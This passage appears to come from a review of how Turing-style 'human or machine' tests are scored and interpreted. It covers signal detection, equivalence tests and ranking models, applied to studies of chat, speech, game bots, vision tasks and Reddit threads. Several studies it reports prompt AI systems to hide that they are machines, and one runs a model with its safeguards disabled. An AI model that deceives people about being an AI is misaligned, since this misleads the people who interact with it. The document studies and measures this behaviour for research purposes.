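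A single d' for a whole group can also hide differences between judges, such as a few who are usually right among many who guess. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* therefore also calculates d' for each participant. When a judge identifies every human correctly, H is 100% and z(H) is infinite, so the calculation needs a correction. *Represented but misread* uses a common one, adding 0.5 to the number of correct verdicts and 1 to the total, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

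### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and measures the evidence against it. A researcher who wants to show that a machine is indistinguishable from people needs an equivalence test, where the starting assumption is that there is a difference large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin in advance and then checks whether the data rule out every difference beyond it in either direction.

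Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to BEAGLE, a simulator of beginners learning to program. BEAGLE writes Python code as real students do, with gaps in knowledge, repeated errors and long spells of debugging. The 71 judges ranged from beginners to professional programmers. Each watched twelve animated recordings of code being written, six by students and six by BEAGLE, and labelled each one real or AI-generated.

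They were right 450 times in 852, or 52.8%. They called 62.2% of the students' recordings real, and 56.6% of BEAGLE's. The second figure looks like a win for the simulator until one sets it beside the first, because the judges leaned towards "real" whatever they were watching. Signal detection separates the two effects:

d' = z(62.2%) − z(56.6%) = 0.15

c = −0.24

Wang and colleagues give d' a standard error of 0.087 and chose a margin of 0.3 in either direction, which they describe as a negligible effect. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. Before rounding, d' is about 0.145, so the calculations are:

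(0.145 + 0.3) ÷ 0.087 = 5.1

(0.145 − 0.3) ÷ 0.087 = −1.78

The first result easily rules out a d' below −0.3. The second has a p value of 0.038, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, so it also rules out a d' above 0.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that BEAGLE's recordings are perceptually equivalent to those of real students within that margin.

With a margin of 0.2, the second calculation becomes (0.145 − 0.2) ÷ 0.087 = −0.63, and the p value rises to about 0.26, so the same 852 verdicts no longer show equivalence. The conclusion depends on whether a d' between 0.2 and 0.3 is small enough to ignore.

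A d' of 0.3 would let judges identify the student 58% of the time in a paired choice. It is close to the 0.34 that separated GPT-4 from people in 2024. If humans pass 67% of the time, a margin of 0.3 allows a machine pass rate as low as about 56%. Someone who wants convincing exercises for trainee teachers may accept that. A researcher who claims that nobody can tell the difference should choose a narrower margin.

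A narrow margin requires many more verdicts. If a machine's true win rate is exactly 50%, a researcher needs roughly 860 independent games to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is within five points of that. This is eight times as many games as LLaMa played among the students.

The word "independent" matters for BEAGLE too. A standard error of 0.087 is what one gets by treating the 852 verdicts as though 852 different people had each given one. In fact, each judge gave twelve. Someone with a good eye for student code will tend to be right repeatedly, and someone with a wrong theory will tend to be wrong repeatedly, so the twelfth verdict adds less information than the first. Statisticians estimate the loss as follows, where m is the number of verdicts per judge and r is the correlation between whether one verdict by a judge is right and whether another is:

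inflation of the variance = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With m at 12 and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance grows by 55% and the standard error of d' rises to about 0.108. The p value for the upper end of the margin rises to about 0.08, so the test fails even with a margin of 0.3. A correlation of 0.02 would be enough to make the test fail. The actual correlation may be lower than that, but a result this close to the limit needs an analysis that allows for correlation.

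The same recordings were also shown to multiple judges. The students' recordings came from a pilot study with 13 sessions, so one unusually tidy or chaotic student could have influenced many verdicts. Recruiting more judges would not solve this, because they would watch the same few students.

Repeated judges are less of a problem in the San Diego experiment. Each participant judged four games but met GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt in only one of them, and LLaMa with its persona prompt in only one. The verdicts behind each interval above therefore came from different judges, although the same person could appear in several games as the human witness.

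### Undecided judges

Some tests let judges say they don't know, and the score depends on how researchers count those answers. Warwick and Shah counted "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine, which raised the chatbot Eugene Goostman's score. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* reports the "not sure" answers but leaves them out when calculating d'.

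Segersven and Henttonen use an identification ratio, a measure from sociological studies in which members of one group try to pass as members of another:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if there are as many correct verdicts as incorrect ones, and −1 if every verdict is incorrect. An undecided verdict adds nothing to the numerator but counts in the denominator, which has the same effect as treating it as half right. The Finnish judges' final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, which gives a ratio of (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03.

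The choice matters more for the 178 provisional verdicts that judges gave after each question. Of these, 66 were correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, a ratio of −0.02, which suggests guessing. Under Warwick and Shah's rule, the same judges would have failed to identify the machine 63% of the time. The Finnish judges always picked a witness, even when uncertain, so counting their least confident verdicts as undecided discards any information in those picks.

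Segersven and Henttonen allow for repeated verdicts by the same judge. They calculated one ratio per participant before testing the provisional verdicts against chance, and they compared methods of questioning with a model that treats each judge's verdicts as linked. That comparison also shows that an average near zero need not mean judges saw no difference, since some evidence misled them and other evidence helped them. Verdicts based on language had a ratio of −0.35, while those based on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models had a ratio of 0.29.

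The main weakness is the small number of final verdicts. The ratio of 0.03 has a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. If undecided verdicts count as half right, judges' true accuracy could be from about 35% to 68%. The model met the preregistered criterion for passing, which was that judges' accuracy should not differ significantly from chance. But the same data are also compatible with judges identifying the human two times out of three.

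### What ten to thirty rounds can show

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) had even fewer verdicts, for a harder task. In its Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats for up to ten minutes with two partners. One is supposed to be a particular friend, and the other imitates that friend. They discuss a problem such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

The researchers first ran 30 rounds in which all three players were people who knew each other. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build an imitation of the paper's lead author from ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. In ten rounds, the judge compared the imitation with a friend of the author who was also posing as him. In another twenty, the judge compared it with the author himself. The last two columns below are calculated from the number of rounds alone.

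| Who the judge compared | Verdicts | 95% interval | Verdicts needed to rule out guessing | Chance of detecting a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person and imitating friend | 17 of 30 picked the real person | 39% to 73% | 21 | 59% |
| System and friend, both imitating the author | 7 of 10 picked the system | 40% to 89% | 9 | 15% |
| Author and system | 13 of 20 picked the author | 43% to 82% | 15 | 42% |

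None of the three results differs significantly from chance, but ten rounds are too few to detect even a fairly large difference reliably. If judges really preferred the system to the friend 70% of the time, only about one ten-round experiment in seven would give a significant result. Ten rounds can show an overwhelming effect, such as judges who are almost never fooled, and can reveal faults in the procedure, but they can't show that two players are equally convincing.

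Wellyanto and colleagues describe their study as powered only for large effects and draw no conclusion about whether the system beats the friends or loses to the author. The system would have passed as the author under the Finnish criterion, even though judges picked the real man 65% of the time. The researchers also point out that their intervals assume independent rounds, but the same groups of friends played several rounds together, so the true uncertainty could be larger than the table shows.

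A single win rate does not always distinguish between three claims: that a system imitates someone better than that person's friends do, that judges pick it over the person, and that judges cannot tell it from the person. Only the last requires a rate near 50% against the real person. A developer who uses the win rate to train a system to resemble people should therefore aim for 50%, not 100%.

### Ranking many systems

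Developers often want to compare dozens of systems or versions of one system, but raw pass rates can mislead when some have played far more games than others. In the 2023 public test, the software chose each machine based on its record so far, so the most successful ones played the most games. The best version of GPT-4 played 855 games. One version of GPT-3.5 played only 21. Its pass rate was 5%, well below ELIZA's 22%, but the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 23%. A list ordered by pass rate would rank it below ELIZA, but 21 games are too few to be confident in that order.

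When judges choose between two witnesses, the Bradley-Terry model turns their verdicts into a single scale. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

A computer finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so one competitor's score can be set to zero, and the human score is the obvious choice. The model closely resembles the signal detection formula for a paired choice, but it uses a slightly different bell curve instead of the normal curve.

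In the San Diego study, every machine was compared only with people, so each machine's score is the natural logarithm of its wins divided by its losses. Among Prolific participants, the scores are 1.13 for GPT-4.5 and 0.61 for LLaMa, both with the persona prompt, and −0.97 for ELIZA. The scoring model predicts that judges comparing GPT-4.5 directly with LLaMa would pick GPT-4.5 as the more human 63% of the time, although the experiment never paired the two.

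When every system plays only the same opponent, the scores add little to a table of win rates. They become useful when systems also play each other and no system has played all the others. A win against a convincing opponent then counts for more than a win against a poor one. The model can also compare two systems through opponents they share, but it cannot compare two groups of systems that have no games linking them.

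TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, updates its ratings after every result. It keeps two numbers for each competitor, an estimate of skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. An unexpected win moves the estimate further than an expected one, and a new competitor's rating moves further than an established one's. TrueSkill can treat an undecided verdict as a draw. It suits a continuous test that keeps adding new versions, because the uncertainty shows which versions need more games. For a fixed set of verdicts, Bradley-Terry is simpler, and its scores do not depend on the order of the games.

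Both methods, in their usual form, give each competitor a single score. If judges find A more human than B, B more human than C, and C more human than A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. This could happen if one system is good at jokes, another at small talk and a third at handling strange questions. A ranking also doesn't show how close the leader is to a person unless people are among the competitors, because one system will come first even if all of them are poor imitations.

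## Tests of speech, games, vision and group discussion

Pass rates and win rates can summarise verdicts on voices or game characters as easily as on typed chat, but the judge has different evidence. In chat, a judge can ask almost anything and has a fair idea of how people answer. A judge who watches a character run down a corridor, or sees dots marking where someone looked in a photograph, may be unable to ask questions and have little idea of what people normally do.

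Researchers also have to decide which people to compare the machine with. Another volunteer at a keyboard is enough for a chat test, but in a shooting game, a beginner, an expert and someone trying to look human would all play differently, and a program might resemble only one of them.

### A shooting game

In 2008, Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Australia, proposed a Turing-style test for game characters. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the 2K BotPrize, the contest that put the test into practice. The entrants were bots, programs that play a game in place of a person. They competed in Unreal Tournament 2004, where armed players score points by killing each other in an arena.

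In the first contest, a judge, a person and a bot fought each other for ten minutes at a time. The judge rated both opponents on a scale from 1 (not humanlike) to 5 (human). Over the tournament, the judge met every person and every bot once. No bot scored higher than any of the people.

The rules removed some easy clues. Players had random names, chat was off, and bots received only information a person in the same position could have had. MIT Technology Review reports that in one early contest the weapons behaved differently from usual, to make play more spontaneous. Judges could still probe their opponents through movement, for example by standing still in front of one to see whether it fired.

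*The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (Tencé, Buche and colleagues, 2010) compares judges who play the game with judges who only watch. Players have less attention for observing a character because they also have to stay alive. Spectators notice more of what the character does but cannot test it. The later Navigation Turing Test used spectators, who watched recordings of characters moving through a game. Tencé and colleagues also point out that a game with few possible actions gives judges little evidence. In Pong, where a player can only slide a paddle, it is hard to guess anything about the opponent's thoughts.

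By 2012 the format had changed. UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012) describes a tournament with about equal numbers of bots and people, where every player carried an extra gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of human judges' tags that marked it as human. UT^2, from a team at the university, and MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, shared the prize with ratings of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%.

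Judges mistook people for bots more often than not, rating them as human 40% of the time, compared with 52% for the two winning bots. This gives a d' of z(40%) − z(52%), or −0.30, for the winners. The bots can't have played more like people than people do, so the judges' idea of human play did not match how the people in the game played.

The contest's design helps to explain the mismatch. The programmers were trying to make their bots look human, while the human players were trying to win. In Turing's game the human witness helps the judge, and in the San Diego experiments the human witnesses at least tried to seem human. A person concentrating on aiming and dodging may do little that looks human. The winners were also the best of several entries, and the highest of several scores tends to overstate how human the winner seems.

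In *MirrorBot*, Polceanu attributes part of the bot's success to copying other players' movements. The copying exploited the judges' expectations, since a judge who hops from side to side and sees an opponent hop back may well take this for a playful reply. Someone trying to win has little reason to hop back, so copying could make the bot seem more human while making its play less typical of people.

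### Speech

Speech-to-speech systems listen to a person and answer aloud. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3, Kimi K1.5, ChatGLM-4.5, Hunyuan-TurboS, Doubao-Pro 1.5 and iFLYTEK Spark. Judges listened to three types of recorded dialogue, in English or Chinese and mostly between 20 and 60 seconds long, and said whether the second speaker was human or machine. They did not talk to the systems themselves.

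- **Human–human.** Two people talk to each other. Some dialogues came from existing collections and others were new recordings.
- **Human–machine.** One of 28 volunteers talks to one of the nine systems in a recording studio.
- **Pseudo-human.** Synthetic voices read both parts of a script, which GPT-4o had either adapted from a real conversation or written from scratch.

The researchers gave the systems considerable help. In most of the human–machine dialogues, they assigned the system a role, such as a friend just back from Europe, and told it not to mention that it was a machine. They discarded recordings in which it did. They also evened out the pauses and the volume, and left out many human dialogues with interruptions because many of the systems could not interrupt. The people in the comparison therefore took turns more tidily than people often do.

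The systems failed despite this help. Of 2,968 verdicts from 397 judges, 73% were correct. Judges were right about 70% of the people, 84% of the speech-to-speech systems and 64% of the scripted voices. No system had a pass rate above 31% in either language.

The overall figure of 73% can mislead because about two-thirds of the test dialogues had a machine as the second speaker, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right about 67% of the time. The separate rates for people and systems are more informative. Judges called 70% of people human but only 16% of the systems, which gives a d' of about 1.5. In the 2024 typed test, the d' for GPT-4 was 0.34.

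Real people passed 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but the English figure probably rests on very few verdicts. The combined rate was 70.3%, barely above the Chinese one. If all these figures come from the same verdicts, only about one in fifty of the verdicts on people, or roughly twenty, concerned English speakers.

Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the dialogues on 18 features to find out what distinguished the machines from people. The systems came close to people in logic, pronunciation and remembering what had been said, but did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress. Their speech had too few fillers such as "um", too few vague words such as "probably" and too little audible breathing. They sounded emotionally flat and rather formal, and they agreed, thanked and apologised too readily. In one example, the system praises a speaker's plan to spend five days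 travelling around Korea as though it were a remarkable decision.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the verdicts because three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed the ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of about two points on a five-point scale. Knowing which speakers were machines may have led the experts to widen the gap between the ratings of people and machines.

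The results for the scripted voices support part of the diagnosis, though. Judges took these voices for human 36% of the time, more than twice as often as the live systems. A voice reading a script doesn't have to understand a question or choose an answer, which suggests that the live systems did worse partly because of how they conversed. But the scripted voices also came from different software, which could account for some of the difference.

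Judges who said they knew AI best were right 79% of the time, against 64% for those who said they knew it least. In typed chat, this knowledge had made no consistent difference. It may help more with voices, but because a large share of the speakers were machines, judges who were just more suspicious would also have scored higher, even if they heard nothing the others missed.

All nine systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do things this test left out. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), a news article, describes a live test of Griffin-Lite, Tavus's video system that can react while the other person is still talking. After a one-minute video call, 26 of 54 people (48%, 95% interval about 35% to 61%) believed they had spoken to a real person. Only 2.4% had believed this of the previous system under the same procedure. The improvement is striking because these judges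 could ask questions and watch a face. Tavus calls the result a pass, but the article does not give the rate at which real people were judged to be real on the same calls.

### Six tasks in language and vision

The largest study outside ordinary chat is *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Mengmi Zhang, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten automated ones. Each judge saw one answer at a time and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. Half of the answers shown came from people.

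The table gives the human judges' results. The d' values are calculated from the two average rates.

| Task | What the judge saw | People judged human | Machines judged human | Best machine | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | A photograph and a description | 67% | 54% | 63% | 0.34 |
| Word association | A cue word and a one-word response | 58% | 53% | 59% | 0.13 |
| Conversation | A transcript | 66% | 53% | 67% | 0.34 |
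| Colour estimation | A photograph and its main colour | 55% | 39% | 42% | 0.40 |
| Object detection | A photograph and three nouns | 53% | 37% | 49% | 0.41 |
| Attention prediction | A photograph and the path of a gaze | 63% | 50% | 57% | 0.33 |

Judges identified 61% of the machines that named colours and 63% of those that named objects, but only 46% of those that wrote captions. However, they also mistook nearly half of the real people's colours and objects for a machine's. After adjusting for this suspicion, judges' accuracy looks much more similar across the tasks. Word association was the hardest to judge, which is unsurprising because a single word provides very little evidence.

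On most tasks, the best machine came within a few percentage points of people. The widest gap was in naming the main colour of a photograph, where judges rated 55% of people's answers as human but only 42% of the best system's. Many of the 37 systems were specialised or are now old, and GPT-4o, a more general model, did better. When the researchers gave it all six tasks without training it for any of them, judges' accuracy in telling its answers from people's ranged from 44% for objects to 56% for gaze. The 44% accuracy means that judges called GPT-4o's lists of objects human about 12 percentage points more often than they did people's lists.

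A good score on the gaze task can mean little if judges don't know what human gaze looks like, and few people have ever watched a recording of someone else's eye movements. As a check, the researchers laid the same eye movements over different photographs, and judges were right only half the time. When the gaze stayed fixed on one random point, judges detected it 82% of the time. They could therefore recognise a broken recording, but they might well miss a model that looked at the wrong parts of a picture.

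In the conversation task, the result depended on whether the program was talking to a person or to another program. Judges called 64% of speakers human when two people talked, and 57% when two programs talked. When a person talked to a program, judges called 68% of the people and 44% of the programs human. This raised d', a measure of how well judges told people and programs apart, from about 0.18 to 0.62, probably because they could compare the two speakers directly. Facebook's chatbot Blenderbot was judged human 67% of the time, the figure in the table, only in conversations with other programs. With a human partner, its rate fell to 49%.

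These judges read finished transcripts. The researchers also built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo and then said which was which. Every verdict was correct, but Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, reports that there were only ten of these conversations, too few to rule out a true accuracy as low as about 72%.

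Besides asking questions, judges could raise personal matters such as age and family, and GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to answer and said that it was an AI. Its messages also differed from people's in length and timing. The researchers then repeated the test with 28 people and 188 trials, using Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. Judges began to make mistakes, although they still detected the model more often as conversations grew longer. The first result therefore depended partly on GPT-3.5 disclosing that it was an AI.

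### Group discussion

In a group discussion, a comment has to sound human and also fit what several other people have said. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, used threads from Reddit, a discussion website. Judges read a post followed by two threads side by side, one written by people and one generated by AI, and tried to pick the human one. The judges could not join the discussion to see how the other participants would respond.

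Bouleimen and colleagues took real Reddit threads from December 2023 and had either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B replace each comment in turn. The generated threads kept the same pattern of replies, user names and profile pictures, and each new comment had about as many words as the one it replaced. The only instruction the models received about character was to behave like Reddit users. The human sample was unusually good because people had posted the comments for their own reasons, whereas paid workers had written the "human" comments in an earlier experiment of this kind.

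After exclusions, 203 judges gave 1,205 verdicts and were right 61% of the time. The generated threads therefore had a win rate of 39%, with Llama 3 at 44% and GPT-4o at 34%. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% exceeds the familiar 30% mark, but both models fall short of 50%. Llama 3's interval, about 40% to 48%, also lies below 50%, so judges could tell its threads from real ones, though not very well.

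Accuracy showed no clear trend as threads grew from one comment to sixteen, although the researchers had expected longer threads to be easier to judge. It was highest at eight comments and close to chance at sixteen, perhaps because judges stopped reading carefully.

Afterwards, the judges wrote down what had helped them. The 58 most accurate mostly mentioned style, especially a polished or formal tone, too much politeness and a lack of sarcasm. Others noticed that the generated users agreed with one another too much or had no real opinions. The researchers had matched the comments for length, but several judges still complained that the generated ones were too long, perhaps because a comment that uses many words to say little can seem longer than it is.

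The researchers held the structure fixed so that judges would compare only the wording. This made the comparison fair, but real people had already decided who replied to whom, how often each person spoke and how much they wrote. A model that had to make those choices might produce a thread in which everyone answers the original post and nobody quarrels. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models can write convincing comments than of whether they can reproduce a group's behaviour, which is what researchers who simulate social media need. Text classifiers also detect persistent differences in tone and style between generated and human replies.

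### One model in several tests

GPT-4o took part in all of these tests except the shooting game, as well as in both kinds of typed chat at San Diego.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o's result | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Typed chat, one witness, with persona prompt | Pass rate 77% | People: 71% |
| Typed chat, two witnesses, no persona prompt | Win rate 21% | Chance: 50% |
| Recorded speech, English | Pass rate 26% | People: 87% |
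| Recorded speech, Chinese | Pass rate 23% | People: 70% |
| Reddit threads | Win rate 34% | Chance: 50% |
| Six language and vision tasks | Judges 44% to 56% correct | Chance: 50% |

GPT-4o seemed more human than people did in one kind of chat, and judges could hardly tell its captions and colour names from human ones. When it spoke aloud, most judges recognised it as a machine within a minute. Comparing these rows doesn't isolate the effect of the type of behaviour, because the instructions, the judges and probably the model version also differed.

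Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, and they also show that a system can seem human in one test and less so in a similar one. Google's image-recognition service was the most convincing system at naming colours, but at naming objects it was well behind Detectron: 35% of its answers were judged human, compared with 49% of Detectron's. Blenderbot scored 18 points lower when it talked with a person than when it talked with a program.

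Passing a test of one kind of behaviour therefore does not show that a system would pass a test of another. A developer who builds a telephone agent on a language model that has passed a text test still has to test the agent by telephone, with callers who can interrupt it.

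## What judges go by when they decide

A win rate or pass rate shows how often judges took a machine for a person, but not why. Some researchers have therefore recorded what judges asked, collected their reasons, or compared their verdicts with measurable features of the text. Judges notice real differences between people and machines, but they also rely on signs that no longer separate the two or that suggest the wrong answer.

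### Questions and reasons

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions in their 2026 three-party study into categories, with some games falling into several. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job. They probed opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested whether the witness knew about things like the weather or the screen layout in 13%. They asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's own examples included arithmetic and chess.

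Judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. They were right least often when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Models have learned from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it. Nonsense may be less like the conversations they were trained on. But few judges tried these more successful tactics, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics themselves helped or whether skilful judges happened to choose them.

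The students' advantage over the Prolific participants suggests that accuracy depends on more than the choice of question. Students asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific participants asked more about emotions and more often invited the witness to say something taboo. But the students were more accurate with every type of question except one.

Judges most often explained their verdicts by linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many cited only a gut feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when judges based them on how directly a witness handled questions or on something the witness didn't know. One judge judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something any AI should know. Models can also imitate ignorance, and in UC San Diego's account Bergen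 attributes their success to making mistakes as a person would.

Some judges who took ELIZA for a person said that it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They were used to chatbots that were more polite and helpful, and apparently took its evasive answers for rudeness or sarcasm. A witness can therefore pass as human because it doesn't behave as the judge expects a machine to, as well as by fitting the judge's idea of a person.

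### Looking for the AI or looking for the person

Judges don't always know what swayed them, so their explanations need checking against their choices. *Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026) does this with 3,824 human judges. It used written answers to questions about eight short stories in which, for example, a character lies, speaks ironically or misunderstands someone. Some answers came from people and others from GPT-4 or, in a second experiment, GPT-5. Neither model was told to sound human.

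Each judge read one story and two correct answers to the same question, one by a person and one by an AI, and gave a single verdict. Half the judges had to pick the AI's answer and half the person's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on pairs that included its own answers. The table gives their sensitivity (d').

| Judge | Source of the AI answers | Told to find the AI | Told to find the person |
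|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

The researchers calculated these values directly from paired choices, without the usual division by √2, so they are larger than values from single verdicts would be. A judge with no preference for the first or second answer would be correct about 75% of the time at a d' of 1.36, rather than the 83% that the standard formula for paired choices gives, and about 55% of the time at a d' of 0.27.

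Asking judges to find the AI's answer is logically the same as asking them to find the person's, because finding one identifies the other. But the instruction seems to affect what judges pay attention to. The researchers measured twelve features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and typos, and estimated how much each one influenced the judges. For GPT-5, judges' use of these features matched the real differences between its answers and people's more closely when they were looking for the AI than when they were looking for the person (0.62 against 0.35 on an index where 1 is a perfect match), although the margins of error overlap.

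Frequent chatbot users were also better at finding GPT-5's answers, but no better at finding the person's. A plausible explanation is that using chatbots teaches people a machine's habits, which are more uniform than people's. Judges told to find the AI could look for those habits, while those told to find the person would have a vaguer idea of what to look for. The experiment did not test this directly.

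GPT-4 scored negatively because it tended to choose the longer answer, whether it was told to find the AI or the person. Its own answers were usually longer than people's, so this helped it find the AI but misled it when it had to find the person. GPT-5 did well under both instructions.

The writing changed between the model generations. A statistical classifier using the twelve features could separate people's answers from GPT-4's 98% of the time and from GPT-5's about 93% of the time. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and still fewer typos.

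Human judges did worse with GPT-5 partly because its answers were more like people's, and partly because many judges were looking for the habits of an earlier model. They still gave considerable weight to length, which no longer helped, and made little use of punctuation and typos, which did. Frequent chatbot users who were looking for the AI had stopped relying on length and used punctuation and typos instead. The second experiment also used answers from a new group of people, which may account for some of the change.

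Judges' explanations did not always match what had influenced their choices. In the GPT-4 experiment, the features that human judges mentioned were fairly close to the ones that had influenced them. In the GPT-5 experiment, judges looking for the AI identified the features that had influenced them no better than chance. GPT-5, when acting as a judge, mentioned many of the features that had influenced it but sometimes reversed their meaning. For example, it described detail and readability as signs of an AI, although it had treated them as signs of a person when choosing. A developer who asks judges why a system failed may therefore get sincere but misleading answers and fix the wrong thing.

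### Signs that judges miss or misread

Length and typos also mattered in a test of moral reasoning. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used 60 scenarios, ranging from everyday choices to whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. Thirty people and two older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family answered yes or no and gave a reason. Then 230 judges, in three groups, said whether each answer came from a human or an AI, with a five-cent bonus for each correct verdict.

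Judges were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. They took short answers, typos and words such as "I" as signs of a person, and people did produce all three more often. The newer model may have been easier to detect because it was more pedantic and repetitive. Both models often restated the question, beginning with a phrase such as "it is appropriate because", and judges noticed this.

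The third group of judges read answers by the older model that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to be as short as people's answers and to include typos. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Length no longer predicted the judges' verdicts. Typos still did, although relying on them didn't help judges, because they were now about as common in the AI's answers as in people's.

The judges also said whether they agreed with each answer. In the most personal dilemmas, they agreed with the models more often than with people. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But the study did not randomly assign what judges believed about who wrote each answer, so judges who found an argument repellent could have concluded for that reason that no person would make it. Judges tended to disagree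 with answers containing words such as "lives" and "save", which are common in cost-benefit arguments. In the rewritten answers, they also tended to attribute answers with similar words to an AI.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* describes a design that separates the two judgments better. American adults compared ten pairs of moral explanations without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They were then told this and guessed which were the computer's. This keeps beliefs about AI out of the ratings, but the ratings could still influence the guesses. If they do, judges could find a system more or less human-like depending on whether they like its opinions.

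*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, the May 2026 study of AI teammates, provides the clearest case of judges missing available evidence. Its 786 participants worked in groups of three, by typed chat, on a survival-ranking exercise, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Some groups included one or two AI agents, either supportive or argumentative, but the researchers did not tell participants about the agents until later. After the task, participants labelled each teammate human, AI or "not sure", which produced 1,572 judgments.

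Participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, and 28% of the human ones. This gives a d' of 0.117 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.257), so any ability to tell them apart was slight. These rates count "not sure" as not answering "AI", but leaving those answers out hardly changes the result. Participants rated the supportive agents as considerably more trustworthy than the argumentative ones, so they were not simply inattentive.

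Participants who suspected a teammate of being an AI used words such as "fast", "script" and "repeating". In groups with two people and one agent, reply speed did not reliably distinguish the agent. Conversational style did, because the agents wrote more conversationally than the people, but participants were more likely to take a chatty teammate for a person. The agents also used more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of".

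A statistical model that used such features picked out the agent in 95.3% of 149 groups with one agent and two people, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. It did just as well without timing information. The comparison with the participants favours the model, which was trained on other groups with the agents labelled and only had to recognise agents of the same design. The participants had no such examples and no warning to look for an AI. Even so, the model's success rules out the idea that they failed because the agents wrote just as people do.

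### The picture of a normal person

If judges compare witnesses with an idea of how a person normally behaves, real people can fail the comparison. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made this an objection to the test itself in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). A judge who meets two witnesses has to call one of them the machine. They argue that half of all people would therefore fail, so whatever the test detects cannot be characteristic of humanity.

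The objection is partly right. Suppose both witnesses are always people and the judge must still call one of them the machine. The average win rate is then 50%. If everyone seems equally human, each person wins about half of their games. But if some people regularly seem more human than others, some will win more than half and others less. Those who win less would fail a test that required a 50% win rate, even though they are human. Whether they make up exactly half of the population depends on how the win rates are spread.

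Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, accepts that people can fail the test and argues that this is no longer a paradox if the test measures normality instead of humanity. Judges pick the witness who seems more normal to them, and what seems normal depends on their own experience. Kabbach cites an online forum where one user suggested exposing machines with a casual remark about September 11th, and another replied that most people on Earth would not get the reference.

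Kabbach's remedy is to pool the verdicts of many judges. Turing wrote of "an average interrogator", which most readers take to mean a person without special expertise. Kabbach reads it mainly as a statistical average, like an astronomer's average of several measurements of a star. One judge may think no human knows as much about Shakespeare as the respondent does, while another may have a friend who does. With enough judges, such differences should cancel out.

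Using a large panel of judges also answers another of Hayes and Ford's complaints, that the rules specify nothing about the judge although the result depends on how perceptive the judge is. A large panel makes the result depend less on any one person, but it still depends on who is on the panel. Kabbach points out that if the judges knew no English and the witnesses wrote only English, the judges would have to guess, and any machine would pass. Kabbach also concedes that human witnesses who are trying to win will behave as they think a normal person should, so the test measures expectations of normal behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

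### What pooling can and cannot remove

Pooling works only on errors that differ between judges. A simple model shows why:

judge's impression = real difference + shared error + personal error

When researchers average the impressions of n independent judges, the typical personal error that remains shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the error that all the judges share stays the same.

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games, or 73% (95% interval about 67% to 78%). Ten times as many games at the same win rate would narrow the interval to about 71% to 75%, but would not bring the estimate closer to 50%.

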